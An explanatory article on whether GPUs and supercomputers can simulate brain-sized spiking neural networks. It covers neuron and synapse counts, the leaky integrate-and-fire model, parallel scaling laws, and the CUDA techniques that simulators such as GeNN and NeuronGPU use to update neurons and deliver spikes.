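# GPU Parallel Computing and the Feasibility of Brain-Scale Simulation

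## What a brain simulation computes

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how a network of neurons behaves over time. The human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, which all work at once. A classical processor carries out one instruction after another, so for decades researchers could simulate only small networks, or larger ones very slowly. This changed with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run thousands of simple operations at the same time, and with supercomputers that join thousands of these chips. The question is whether such parallel machines can now run something like a brain.

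The question of whether brain-scale simulation is feasible has three meanings. One is whether a computer can run a spiking network with as many neurons and connections as a brain. Neurons in a spiking network communicate by brief electrical pulses, as real ones do. Their wiring need not match that of any actual brain, and the network's builders can connect them largely at random.

It may instead concern emulation, which is far more demanding. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation if it produces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary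 never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Most computational neuroscientists use "simulation" more broadly, for any numerical run of a neural model.

Finally, the question may be whether a machine carries out as many operations per second as a brain. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the human brain. The range is wide partly because a brain has no instruction counter, and each estimate depends on what its author counts as an operation. A machine can reach any of these figures without simulating neurons, and it can still have too little memory to hold a brain's connections.

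### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons and occasionally sends out its own, a pulse of about a millisecond called a spike. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre and reaches other neurons through one-way connections called synapses. Each synapse has a weight, which sets how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron and whether it pushes that neuron towards firing or away from it. Each synapse also has a delay, the time between the sending of a spike and its effect, which ranges from a fraction of a millisecond to tens of milliseconds.

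In most models all spikes are identical and differ only in which neuron fired and when, so a program can represent a spike by little more than the sender's index number. The spike traffic is still heavy. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, sends up to around ten spikes per second to thousands of others, with a timing precision finer than a millisecond, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*.

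### How many neurons and synapses

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Textbooks long gave 100 billion, generally without a source, until a Brazilian group counted the cells in 2009. The group dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and stained for a neuronal protein to tell neurons from other cells. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) breaks the total down by region. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about a tenth of its mass, holds 69 billion neurons. The cortex makes up 82% of the mass but holds only 16 billion. A simulation of the whole cortex therefore leaves out about four fifths of the brain's neurons.

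The evidence for the total of 86 billion neurons is thin. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men. With a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and a sample of four, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, which gives a range of 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, by the same method, gave an average of 67 billion and a range of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter on average, but scaling their mean in proportion to weight raises it only to 79 billion, and Goriely found no clear relation between weight and neuron number among the five brains. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the established figure and stresses how hard post-mortem research on human brains is. The dispute matters little for simulation, because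 the top of the combined range, 99 billion, is less than twice the bottom, 61 billion.

Neuron counts for the cortex alone vary more. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more. Most authors use figures of 16 to 20 billion.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons, and they matter more because they outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one and take up most of a simulation's memory. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) measured the volume of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, and multiplied it by the density of synapses in electron microscope samples. The average for five young men was 164 trillion synapses. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gave a round figure of 150 trillion. Divided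 among about 20 billion neurons, this comes to about 7,000 synapses each. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives the same average in its entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*.

Higher figures have weaker support. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists a published estimate of 3.6 × 10¹⁴, which assumes an average of 29,800 synapses per neuron. According to the entry, this average does not appear in the primary source, which gives 1,000 to 10,000 for a typical neuron.

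All these estimates cover only the cortex. For the whole brain, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, settles on "probably about 10¹⁴" synapses and notes that other websites give values up to 10¹⁵ without a citation. One popular figure, 7 × 10¹⁴, comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses. AI Impacts suspects an error in this figure. The likely error is that the calculation applies a cortical average to every neuron in the brain, although most neurons are in the cerebellum. The evidence suggests a total from somewhat above 10¹⁴ to several times that.

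A total synapse count does not specify which neurons connect to which, so the builders of a brain-sized network have to assign connections statistically. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, for instance, assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex and multiplies that density by the volume of each area. After determining which groups of neurons a set of synapses should link, it distributes the synapses at random among the possible pairs, and some model neurons end up with a synapse onto themselves. The resulting network has a realistic number of connections but does not reproduce the wiring of any particular brain.

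### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most very large simulations use point neurons, which have no spatial shape and only one voltage. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Its equation is:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. E is the resting voltage, typically about −65 millivolts. The term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest more strongly the further away it is. I(t) is the total current flowing in through the synapses at time t, and R, the resistance of the membrane, converts that current into a voltage. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage changes. With τ at 10 milliseconds and no input, any deviation from rest shrinks to 37% of its size in 10 milliseconds.

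The equation alone never produces a spike, so the model includes a rule for spiking. When V reaches a threshold, such as −50 millivolts, the neuron emits a spike, V drops to a reset value, and the neuron's input has no effect for about two milliseconds.

Suppose a steady input current makes R · I equal to 10 millivolts. The voltage rises from −65 towards −55 and levels off below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire. If the current doubles, the voltage rises towards −45 instead and crosses the threshold after about 14 milliseconds. If the neuron resets to its resting voltage and pauses for two milliseconds after each spike, it fires roughly 63 times per second. Real input is much less regular. Each incoming spike adds a small current to I(t), in proportion to the weight of its synapse, which decays within milliseconds. These added currents make one neuron's equation depend on the spikes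 of thousands of others.

Between spikes the equation has an exact solution. If the current stays constant during a short step of length h, then:

V(t + h) = E + R · I + (V(t) − E − R · I) · e^(−h/τ)

The exponential factor is the same at every step, so a program can calculate it once and store it. For a step of 0.1 milliseconds and a τ of 10 milliseconds, it is about 0.990. Updating a neuron then takes only a few additions and multiplications.

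The model leaves out the branching shape of the cell and the chemistry of its membrane. More detailed models include them but need much more arithmetic and biological data. Point neurons still reproduce some basic features of real activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on a widely used model of the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons fire irregularly and out of step with one another, at biologically plausible rates. Senk and colleagues acknowledge that such simple components, and the limited data available when the model appeared in 2014, restrict what it can explain.

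### The simulation loop

A simulation has two phases. During construction the program creates the neurons and their connections, or the rules for generating those connections. It then enters a loop, and each pass through the loop moves the network forward by one small step of biological time:

1. The program updates every neuron. It reads the input due in this step, calculates the new voltage and checks it against the threshold.
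2. It collects the index numbers of the neurons that have just fired and sends them to every processor that holds some of their targets.
3. It delivers the spikes. For each one, it finds the sender's outgoing synapses and adds each synapse's weight to the input of the target neuron. The delay determines where the weight goes: a spike with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds goes into the slot that the target will read 15 steps later, if a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds.
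4. It advances the clock and starts again.

Senk and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the longest usual time step for simulations of this kind, so each second of biological time requires at least 10,000 passes. Some very large simulations use 1-millisecond steps, which cuts the number of passes tenfold but makes spike timing less precise.

Within one step, the neuron updates are independent of one another because a spike takes effect only after its delay, so a machine with enough processors could update all the neurons at once. The 10,000 steps must run in order, because a neuron's voltage in each step depends on its voltage in the step before. Extra processors can therefore only reduce the computing time for each step.

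### Measuring the work

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. It is the basic unit of work in a spiking simulation because the third step of the loop has to handle every event. In ten seconds of biological time, the network reviewed by Senk and colleagues produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, an average of nearly 3,900 events per spike. With about 77,000 neurons and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the same ten seconds require 7.7 billion neuron updates, almost as many as the synaptic events. A step of 1 millisecond would reduce the updates to 770 million, but a network with the same activity would still produce 9.6 billion events.

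The standard measure of speed is the real-time factor, the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. At a factor of 1, the simulation keeps pace with a living brain. At 65, it takes 65 seconds to calculate one second of activity, and at 0.5 it runs twice as fast as biology. Senk and colleagues count only time spent in the simulation loop and leave out network construction. Construction can take considerable time and energy, so a simulation with a low real-time factor may still take a long time to start.

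For simplicity, the worked examples assume a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving 3 spikes per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per biological second. Both inputs are on the low side of what the evidence allows. The neocortex alone probably has more than 10¹⁴ synapses, and with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ the load would rise to about 10¹⁵ events per biological second.

The firing rate is the less certain of the two, since nobody has recorded every neuron in a human brain. Three spikes per second is close to the average in the model of one square millimetre, which produced 2.47 million spikes in ten seconds, or 3.2 per neuron per second. Energy estimates also support a low average. Zanichelli and colleagues divided the resting energy budget of a fruit fly's brain by its number of neurons and by the estimated energy used per spike, and calculated a maximum of about 4 spikes per second. They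 call the calculation highly approximate, and a result for flies is weak evidence about humans. At ten spikes per second, the top of the range that Golosio and colleagues give for cortical neurons, the round case would produce 10¹⁵ events.

The simulation must also update each neuron at every time step. At 10,000 steps per second, 86 billion neurons need 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates per biological second, which is more than the number of synaptic events. A 1-millisecond step reduces this to 8.6 × 10¹³. To run the round-number case in real time, a machine must handle 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. At a real-time factor of 65, it must handle about 4.6 × 10¹² per second, and simulating an hour of brain activity takes nearly three days.

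## What a serial processor can and cannot do

A single conventional processor core falls short of 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second by a factor of at least 100,000. The gap comes partly from the limited switching speed of its circuits and partly from a design that stores data in one place and does arithmetic in another.

### The von Neumann bottleneck

Most computers follow a plan that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote down in 1945, in an unfinished report on a machine called EDVAC. The memory holds both the program and its data. The processor fetches an instruction, fetches the numbers it needs, does the arithmetic, writes back the result and goes on to the next instruction.

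In a lecture published in 1978, John Backus, the originator of the programming language Fortran, described the computer in its simplest form as a processor, a store and a tube that carries one word at a time between them. A word is a small unit of data, such as a single number. Backus identified the tube as the weak point of this design and called it the von Neumann bottleneck, because a program can change the store only by "pumping single words back and forth" through it. George Washington University's *Introduction* to von Neumann and functional programming reproduces the passage.

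The bottleneck matters most when a machine has to perform the same operation on thousands of numbers. Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, gives the example of a program that totals a bill by multiplying each item's price by the quantity ordered and adding the products. The multiplications are independent, but a conventional program does them one at a time. A model neuron's input is the same kind of sum, with synaptic weights in place of prices and arriving spikes in place of quantities.

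Backus wanted to replace both the machines and their programming languages. He described a design by Gyula Mago with up to a million small cells, each with its own processor and a very small memory. *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a memo from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that parallelism solves the bottleneck whatever the style of language. Programmers usually write GPU code in extensions of conventional languages, which supports the memo's argument.

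Modern processors ease the problem with caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data and the data stored next to it. Caches help when a program reads memory in order or soon reuses the same data. They help less with delivering spikes, because one spike goes to thousands of neurons whose data may be scattered across memory.

### A brain on one core

A core running at 3 gigahertz (GHz) goes through 3 × 10⁹ clock cycles per second, and a simple operation takes at least one cycle. If each synaptic event took one cycle, simulating one biological second in the round-number case would take 3 × 10¹⁴ / (3 × 10⁹) = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Simulating an hour of brain activity would take about 11 years.

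One cycle per event is an underestimate, because delivering a spike means reading and writing memory. A random access to main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles. If every event waits for one such access, simulating one second of biological activity takes 3 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ seconds, almost a year, and simulating an hour takes about 3,400 years. A well-written program would fall between the two estimates, since it can store each neuron's outgoing synapses side by side and request several items from memory at once.

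Both estimates leave out the neuron updates, which would add 80 hours at 0.1-millisecond steps and one cycle per update. They also assume a memory large enough for 10¹⁴ synapses, which no ordinary computer has. Small networks are much easier to simulate. The model of one square millimetre of cortex produces 960 million events per biological second, which by the same arithmetic would take one core between a third of a second and a minute and a half to deliver.

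### Why clock speeds levelled off

Until the mid-2000s, researchers could expect the next processor to run their programs faster without any change to the code. This depended on a regularity called Dennard scaling. The power a chip spends on switching is approximately:

P = α · C · V² · f

Here α is the share of the time that the circuits are switching, C is their capacitance (the charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. When engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by a factor of S, the capacitance and voltage can both fall by the same factor, while the frequency rises by it. The switching power of each circuit element then falls by a factor of S², according to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame. Its area falls by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With S at 1.4, each generation of chips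 had twice as many transistors in the same area and ran 40% faster on the same power.

The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch and very small transistors leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed while S is 1.4 and the frequency still rises by 40%, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor. Twice as many transistors share the same area, so the heat doubles. *Dennard scaling*, a set of online notes on computer hardware, traces the first signs of trouble to a Pentium 4 processor of 2004 and dates the breakdown to around 2006. Slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis put the practical limit on clock speed since then at around 4 GHz, although the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz for short periods.

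Faster clocks would not have been enough. Had frequencies risen by 40% every two years from 2006 to 2026, a 3 GHz core would now run at nearly 90 GHz. It would still need about an hour to simulate each second of brain activity, even if it processed one event per cycle.

As transistors continued to shrink, more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used them to add cores. Senk and colleagues describe a machine with 128 conventional cores, each handling only several hundred neurons of the square-millimetre model.

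### What one core can compute in principle

A serial machine can compute anything that a parallel machine can, given enough time and memory. To imitate one step of a thousand processors, it does each processor's work in turn and stores the new results separately from the old ones until it has finished all thousand, so that every calculation uses values from the correct step. Alan Turing's universal machine is a simple serial device that can imitate any other computer. Chater and Oaksford (1990) conclude from this, in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, that hardware places almost no limit on which machines a program can simulate.

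Researchers simulated parallel networks long before they had sizable parallel hardware. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) describes a network of 26 units and 138 links that models how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Units that fit the same orientation excite one another and inhibit their rivals until one interpretation dominates. In the model, all the units act at once, but the simulator runs a separate piece of code for each unit and link. Feldman and colleagues report that too many connections seriously slow such simulations.

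Parallel hardware reduces the time a brain simulation takes, by an amount that depends on how much of the work the processors can share. It does not change whether the simulation is possible in principle.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that this amount is often small. Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one processor. A share s of that time goes on work that has to run serially, and the remaining 1 − s on work that N processors can divide equally. The parallel run then takes s + (1 − s)/N, and the speed-up is:

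Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. A serial share of 0.01% therefore caps the speed-up at 10,000. The table also gives the efficiency, which is the speed-up divided by the number of processors.

| Processors | Speed-up with a serial share of 0.01% | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 909 | 91% |
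| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 1% |

A speed-up of 10,000 would reduce the time needed to simulate one second of brain activity from 28 hours on one core to 10 seconds, which is still ten times slower than real time. Real-time simulation would require less than 0.001% of the work to be serial.

Many engineers took Amdahl's argument as a reason not to build machines with thousands of processors. Gustafson (1988) responded in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs, which simulated a beam under stress, surface waves and an unstable fluid, had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives them speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021.

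Gustafson's explanation was that people with a larger machine run larger problems. A physicist with a thousand times more processors will use a finer grid or more particles, and the run will take about as long as before. The serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′) · N to do the same work, so that:

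Scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1) · s′

With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 1%, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 1,014, while Amdahl's gives 91. Gustafson's figure is relative to a hypothetical serial run, because one processor would take far too long to solve a problem of that size.

The two formulas are consistent. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that they are mathematically identical and that the dispute arose from misreading them. In the example, the hypothetical serial run takes 1,014 units of time, of which the serial part takes 0.01, or about 0.001%. Amdahl's formula with this smaller share also gives a speed-up of 1,014. Enlarging the problem improves the speed-up because the serial part becomes a smaller share of the work.

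*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) adds two qualifications that matter for brain simulation. First, doing a thousand times more work may not mean solving a problem a thousand times larger. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, the problem can be only about 32 times larger. Brain simulation avoids this difficulty because a neuron has several thousand synapses regardless of the network's size, so doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the number of synaptic events. Second, the argument for unlimited scaled speed-up assumes that each processor communicates only with its immediate neighbours. Physical simulations often meet this condition, but many neurons connect to distant parts of the brain.

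### Strong and weak scaling

Amdahl was measuring what computer scientists now call strong scaling, which is how much faster a fixed problem runs on more processors. Gustafson was measuring weak scaling, which is whether the run time stays constant when the problem and the machine grow together. If a network of one million neurons takes 10 seconds to simulate on one processor, perfect strong scaling would cut this to 0.01 seconds on a thousand processors. Perfect weak scaling would let the thousand processors simulate a billion neurons in 10 seconds.

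Small networks soon reach the limits of strong scaling. Senk and colleagues review a 2018 experiment that ran the square-millimetre model on a cluster of up to 32 conventional computers. The real-time factor was 4.6 with three computers and 2.5 with twelve, so four times the hardware less than doubled the speed. Using more than twelve computers did not make the simulation any faster. For weak scaling, Senk and colleagues recommend simulating larger parts of the brain at the same level of detail, for example by linking patches from several cortical areas.

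### The 100-step argument

The speed of human reactions gives some evidence that the brain works in parallel. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard published this argument in 1982, and Feldman and colleagues restated it in 1987. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its input, so only about a hundred neurons can respond one after another in that time. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for these tasks and were much less general. If the brain does a comparable amount of work in a hundred steps, it must do a great deal in each step.

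Recordings from monkeys support the premise that each stage is fast. Treves (1997) reports experiments on face-responsive neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques. A few tens of milliseconds of the neurons' firing carried a large proportion of the information about which face the animal had seen.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn did not dispute the timing, but they thought it proved very little. In their 1988 critique of connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, they replied that the argument excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains carry out mental processes in the same way as electronic computers. They doubted that a neuron's firing is always the right unit to count, since slower and faster chemical processes also take place in the cell. They also pointed out that a system that manipulates symbols can do so in parallel, so the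 argument does not favour neural networks over symbolic theories of the mind.

Mallon's lecture notes explain that a number of steps means little until it is clear how much one step can contain. Pressing a print button, for example, is one step for the user but many for the computer.

Chater and Oaksford accept some of this but argue that the constraint still excludes many algorithms. One way to add two numbers is to subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first, repeating until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this method would take a million steps. Even a limit of 10,000 steps, a hundred times higher than Feldman and Ballard thought, would exclude it.

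The argument seems right that fast recognition cannot depend on a long chain of neural events, even if the number 100 is far off. It does not apply to slow reasoning, which can take minutes and hence many thousands of steps, and it does not establish how much of the brain's activity a given task requires.

It also does not show that a computer needs to be as parallel as a brain, since electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons. If a hundred steps take half a second, each step lasts 5 milliseconds, and a 3 GHz core goes through 15 million cycles in that time. In the round-number case, a brain processes 1.5 × 10¹² synaptic events in the same 5 milliseconds. The core's speed makes up for part of the brain's parallelism, but the same factor of 100,000 remains, as the core would have to process 100,000 events per cycle to keep up.

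### Time steps in order

A simulation has many more sequential steps than the hundred in Feldman and Ballard's argument. Simulating half a second of activity in 0.1-millisecond steps takes 5,000 passes through the simulation loop. Each pass needs the result of the one before, so a second machine cannot start the second half of the run early.

The time for one pass has two parts. One is the work that the cores share, and it shrinks as their number grows. The other is a fixed cost for starting the step, exchanging spikes and waiting for the slowest core. If W is the number of synaptic events in a step, r the number each core can handle per second and L the fixed cost, then:

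Time per step = W / (N · r) + L

In the round-number case, W is 3 × 10¹⁰. We set r to 3 × 10⁹, one event per cycle, and assume for illustration that L is 20 microseconds. To run at biological speed, the machine must finish each step within 100 microseconds.

| Cores | Shared work per step | Total time per step | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 µs | 120 µs | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 µs | 30 µs | 0.3 |
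| 10,000,000 | 1 µs | 21 µs | 0.21 |

The last nine million cores save only 9 microseconds per step, and adding more cannot bring the real-time factor below 0.2. Extra cores help more with simulating a larger network than with running the same one faster. If both the neurons and the cores in the first row double, each step still takes 120 microseconds, as long as the fixed overhead stays the same.

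Synaptic delays let processors exchange spikes less often. If the shortest delay between neurons on different processors is 1.5 milliseconds, each processor can compute 15 steps of 0.1 milliseconds before exchanging spikes, but it still has to compute them in order. Senk and colleagues consider a speed of a hundred times real time, which leaves one microsecond for each step, about as long as a single message between computers takes to arrive.

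Running many simulations side by side does not solve the problem either. Senk and colleagues note that researchers often need the result of one simulation before they can design the next, and that the biological processes of interest unfold over minutes and hours. Simulating an hour of learning in 0.1-millisecond steps requires 36 million consecutive passes. At a real-time factor of 1, this takes an hour, no matter how many other networks the machine runs at the same time.

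## How a GPU runs a network of spiking neurons

In each 0.1-millisecond step, the model of one square millimetre of cortex requires about 77,000 neuron updates and, on average, 96,000 synaptic events. A GPU can work on thousands of these at once. The neuron updates suit it well because they are independent and nearly identical. Delivering the spikes is harder because each event involves very little arithmetic and writes to an unpredictable place in memory.

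### Inside the chip

NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for scientific computing, builds its chips from units called streaming multiprocessors. The RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs, has 128 of them, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. Each multiprocessor contains 128 arithmetic units, for a total of 16,384.

The multiprocessor fetches instructions for its arithmetic units and issues each one to a warp, a group of 32 threads. A thread is one sequence of calculations, such as the update of one neuron, and all 32 threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different data. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) explains that if a condition in the program sends a warp's threads down two different branches, the warp runs one branch after the other, switching off the threads that are not on the current branch. The warp therefore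 takes as long as both branches together.

Each multiprocessor has a small, fast on-chip memory, typically 48 to 164 kilobytes, that its threads can use to share results. The GPU's main memory, or global memory, holds many gigabytes in separate chips, and a read from it can take hundreds of clock cycles. Conventional processors use large caches to avoid such waits, while a GPU keeps many more threads in progress than it has arithmetic units. When a warp must wait for data, the multiprocessor switches to another warp that is ready, as Knight and Nowotny (2018) describe in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*. With enough threads, the arithmetic units are rarely idle.

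Switching between warps does not help if the memory is already moving as much data as it can, and scattered reads waste much of that capacity. Global memory transfers data in 32-byte pieces. If the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring 4-byte numbers, the GPU fetches four pieces and uses every byte. If each number lies in a different piece, the GPU fetches 32 pieces, or 1,024 bytes, and uses only 128 bytes. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* gives this as the worst case, with 12.5% of the fetched data used.

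NVIDIA's *Unlock GPU Performance* measures the penalty with a program that doubles every number in a long list. Reading the list in order took 268 megabytes of memory traffic, and reading it in scattered order took 2.15 gigabytes. The transfer rates imply that the in-order reads took about 1.7 milliseconds and the scattered reads about 7.4.

### From disguised graphics to CUDA

Early GPUs could only be programmed through software for drawing images. To use them, scientists had to write their calculations as shaders, small programs that compute the position of a corner or the colour of a pixel, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. The technology news site The Next Platform describes researchers who made a GPU multiply matrices by having it draw a triangle. The group later developed Brook, a forerunner of CUDA, and one member, Ian Buck, moved to NVIDIA.

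*Democratic Population Decisions Result in Robust Policy-Gradient Learning* (Richmond, Buesing and colleagues, 2011) mentions a spiking simulator by Bernhard and Keriven that translated the network into graphics operations. The simulator let neurons connect only within a limited neighbourhood to reduce communication.

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007 as a small extension of the programming languages C and C++. The programmer writes an ordinary function, called a kernel, that describes the work of one thread, and states how many threads should run it. A loop that updates 77,000 neurons one after another becomes a kernel that updates neuron number i, and the GPU runs 77,000 copies of it, each with a different value of i.

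CUDA also let a thread read from and write to any address in the GPU's memory, which spike delivery depends on. Beyond3D's *Previous Limitations of the GPGPU Model* points out that Direct3D 10, one of the main graphics interfaces of the time, did not support such access.

CUDA programs group their threads into blocks. Threads in the same block can share on-chip memory and wait for one another, but different blocks must be able to run in any order. This allows the same program to run on a small GPU or a large one, but it also makes synchronizing all the blocks slow. Programs usually do this by ending one kernel and starting another. CUDA also has a command for a barrier across all blocks, but NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024) describes it as slow and recommends avoiding it.

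A spiking simulation cannot easily avoid synchronization barriers. The GPU must finish updating the neurons before it has a complete list of spikes, and it must finish delivering those spikes before the next update. At two barriers per step, simulating one second of biological time in 0.1-millisecond steps requires 20,000 barriers. They add to the fixed time per step that extra processors cannot reduce.

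### Updating the neurons

GeNN, a simulator developed at the University of Sussex, gives each neuron its own thread, which carries out the whole update. GeNN stores the voltages of neighbouring neurons side by side, so a warp can read all 32 of its voltages from 128 consecutive bytes.

When a neuron spikes, its thread takes a different branch from the others in its warp and slows them down. This rarely matters, because at an average of 3.2 spikes per second per neuron, a warp of 32 neurons contains a spike in only about 1% of steps.

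When a neuron spikes, its thread adds the neuron's index to a list in on-chip memory. GeNN then combines the lists from all the blocks into one list in global memory. In the square-millimetre model, this list has about 25 entries per step.

### Delivering the spikes

Most pairs of neurons are not connected. A table with a 4-byte weight for every possible pair in the square-millimetre model would take up 24 gigabytes, and about 95% of its entries would be empty. GeNN uses a sparse table that lists only existing synapses, and fits the whole model into 3.1 gigabytes.

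In the small example table below, each row belongs to one sending neuron, and each entry gives a target, a weight and a delay.

| Sender | Synapses | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | D, 0.5, 1.0 ms | F, 0.2, 0.8 ms | H, 0.4, 1.5 ms |
| B | 2 | E, 0.6, 1.2 ms | H, 0.3, 1.5 ms | (empty) |
| C | 1 | D, 0.1, 0.9 ms | (empty) | (empty) |

GeNN assigns a thread to each column. When A spikes, three threads handle its three synapses at the same time, then move on to the row of the next neuron that spiked. If each spike had one thread that went along the sender's row, almost the entire GPU would be idle, because there are only 25 spikes per step.

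Knight and Nowotny give the example of 10,000 neurons that each fire 10 times per second and connect to 10% of another group of the same size. Only about 10 neurons spike in each step, but their rows have over 1,000 columns, so assigning a thread to each column instead of each spiking neuron uses a hundred times as many threads. Neighbouring threads also read neighbouring entries, which avoids the slowdown from scattered reads.

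A thread adds the weight to the target's input slot for the step in which the spike takes effect. These writes are still scattered, because the slots of D, F and H may be far apart in memory even though their entries in A's row are side by side.

Two threads may also update the same slot at once. Suppose A and B spike in the same step. Both have a synapse onto H with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, so both weights belong in the same slot. If the slot already contains 1.0, it should end up with 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. But both threads may read 1.0 before either writes. One then writes 1.4, the other overwrites it with 1.3, and A's spike is lost. Programmers call this a race condition. In a real table with thousands of columns, the two threads often belong to different warps, whose relative timing is unpredictable.

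In the square-millimetre model, a neuron receives an average of 1.2 synaptic events per step, so spikes often share targets. Spikes with the same target collide only if their delays also match and their threads reach the slot at nearly the same moment. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for a Chinese supercomputer, describes such collisions as occasional and scattered across memory. Collisions depend on the network's wiring and activity, so sharing out the incoming spikes differently cannot prevent them.

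The usual remedy is an atomic operation, which reads a number, changes it and writes it back without interference from other threads. NVIDIA's chips have special hardware for this. Threads updating the same slot must take turns, which slows the simulation when many of them collide. The order of the additions can also vary from run to run, and because rounding depends on that order, two runs of the same simulation may differ in the last digits. In a network that is sensitive to small changes, the spikes may eventually differ too.

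Another remedy is to divide the target neurons among the threads, so that only one thread ever writes to a given neuron. In CerebroSim, each thread goes through all the spikes that have arrived and handles only the synapses onto its own neurons. Feng and colleagues report that this delivers spikes substantially faster than using locks and atomic operations. However, CerebroSim runs on processors with a few hundred cores each, and having every thread check every spike could add more overhead on a GPU with many thousands of threads.

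GeNN has a similar alternative format, which stores a grid with one bit for each possible pair of neurons, set to 1 if a synapse exists and 0 if not. Each target neuron has its own thread, which goes through the list of spikes, checks the relevant bits and adds up the input. In one of Knight and Nowotny's networks, this format used less than 30% of the memory that the sparse table did. A single bit can't store an individual weight, so the format suits groups of synapses that all have the same strength. The threads also make many checks that find no synapse, nine out of ten at a connection probability of 10%.

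Simulators differ in where they keep a spike until its delay has passed. GeNN delivers it immediately to a slot for a future step. *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuronGPU, which keeps the spike at the sending neuron and sorts that neuron's synapses into groups by delay. A counter records the spike's age in steps, and whenever the age matches the next group's delay, the GPU delivers the spike to that group. The program stores only three numbers for each waiting spike, however many synapses the neuron has. NeuronGPU ran the square-millimetre model about 30% faster than GeNN on the same chip, and Golosio and colleagues think the main reason was how it handles spikes.

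Plasticity makes the sparse table harder to use. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if its sender fires shortly before its target, and weaker if the order is reversed. When a neuron fires, the simulator has to find its incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones. The table is sorted by sender, so the incoming synapses are spread over thousands of rows. GeNN builds a second table sorted by target, which doubles the memory for the connections, and the weights still have to be read from scattered locations in memory.

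### Time-driven and event-driven updating

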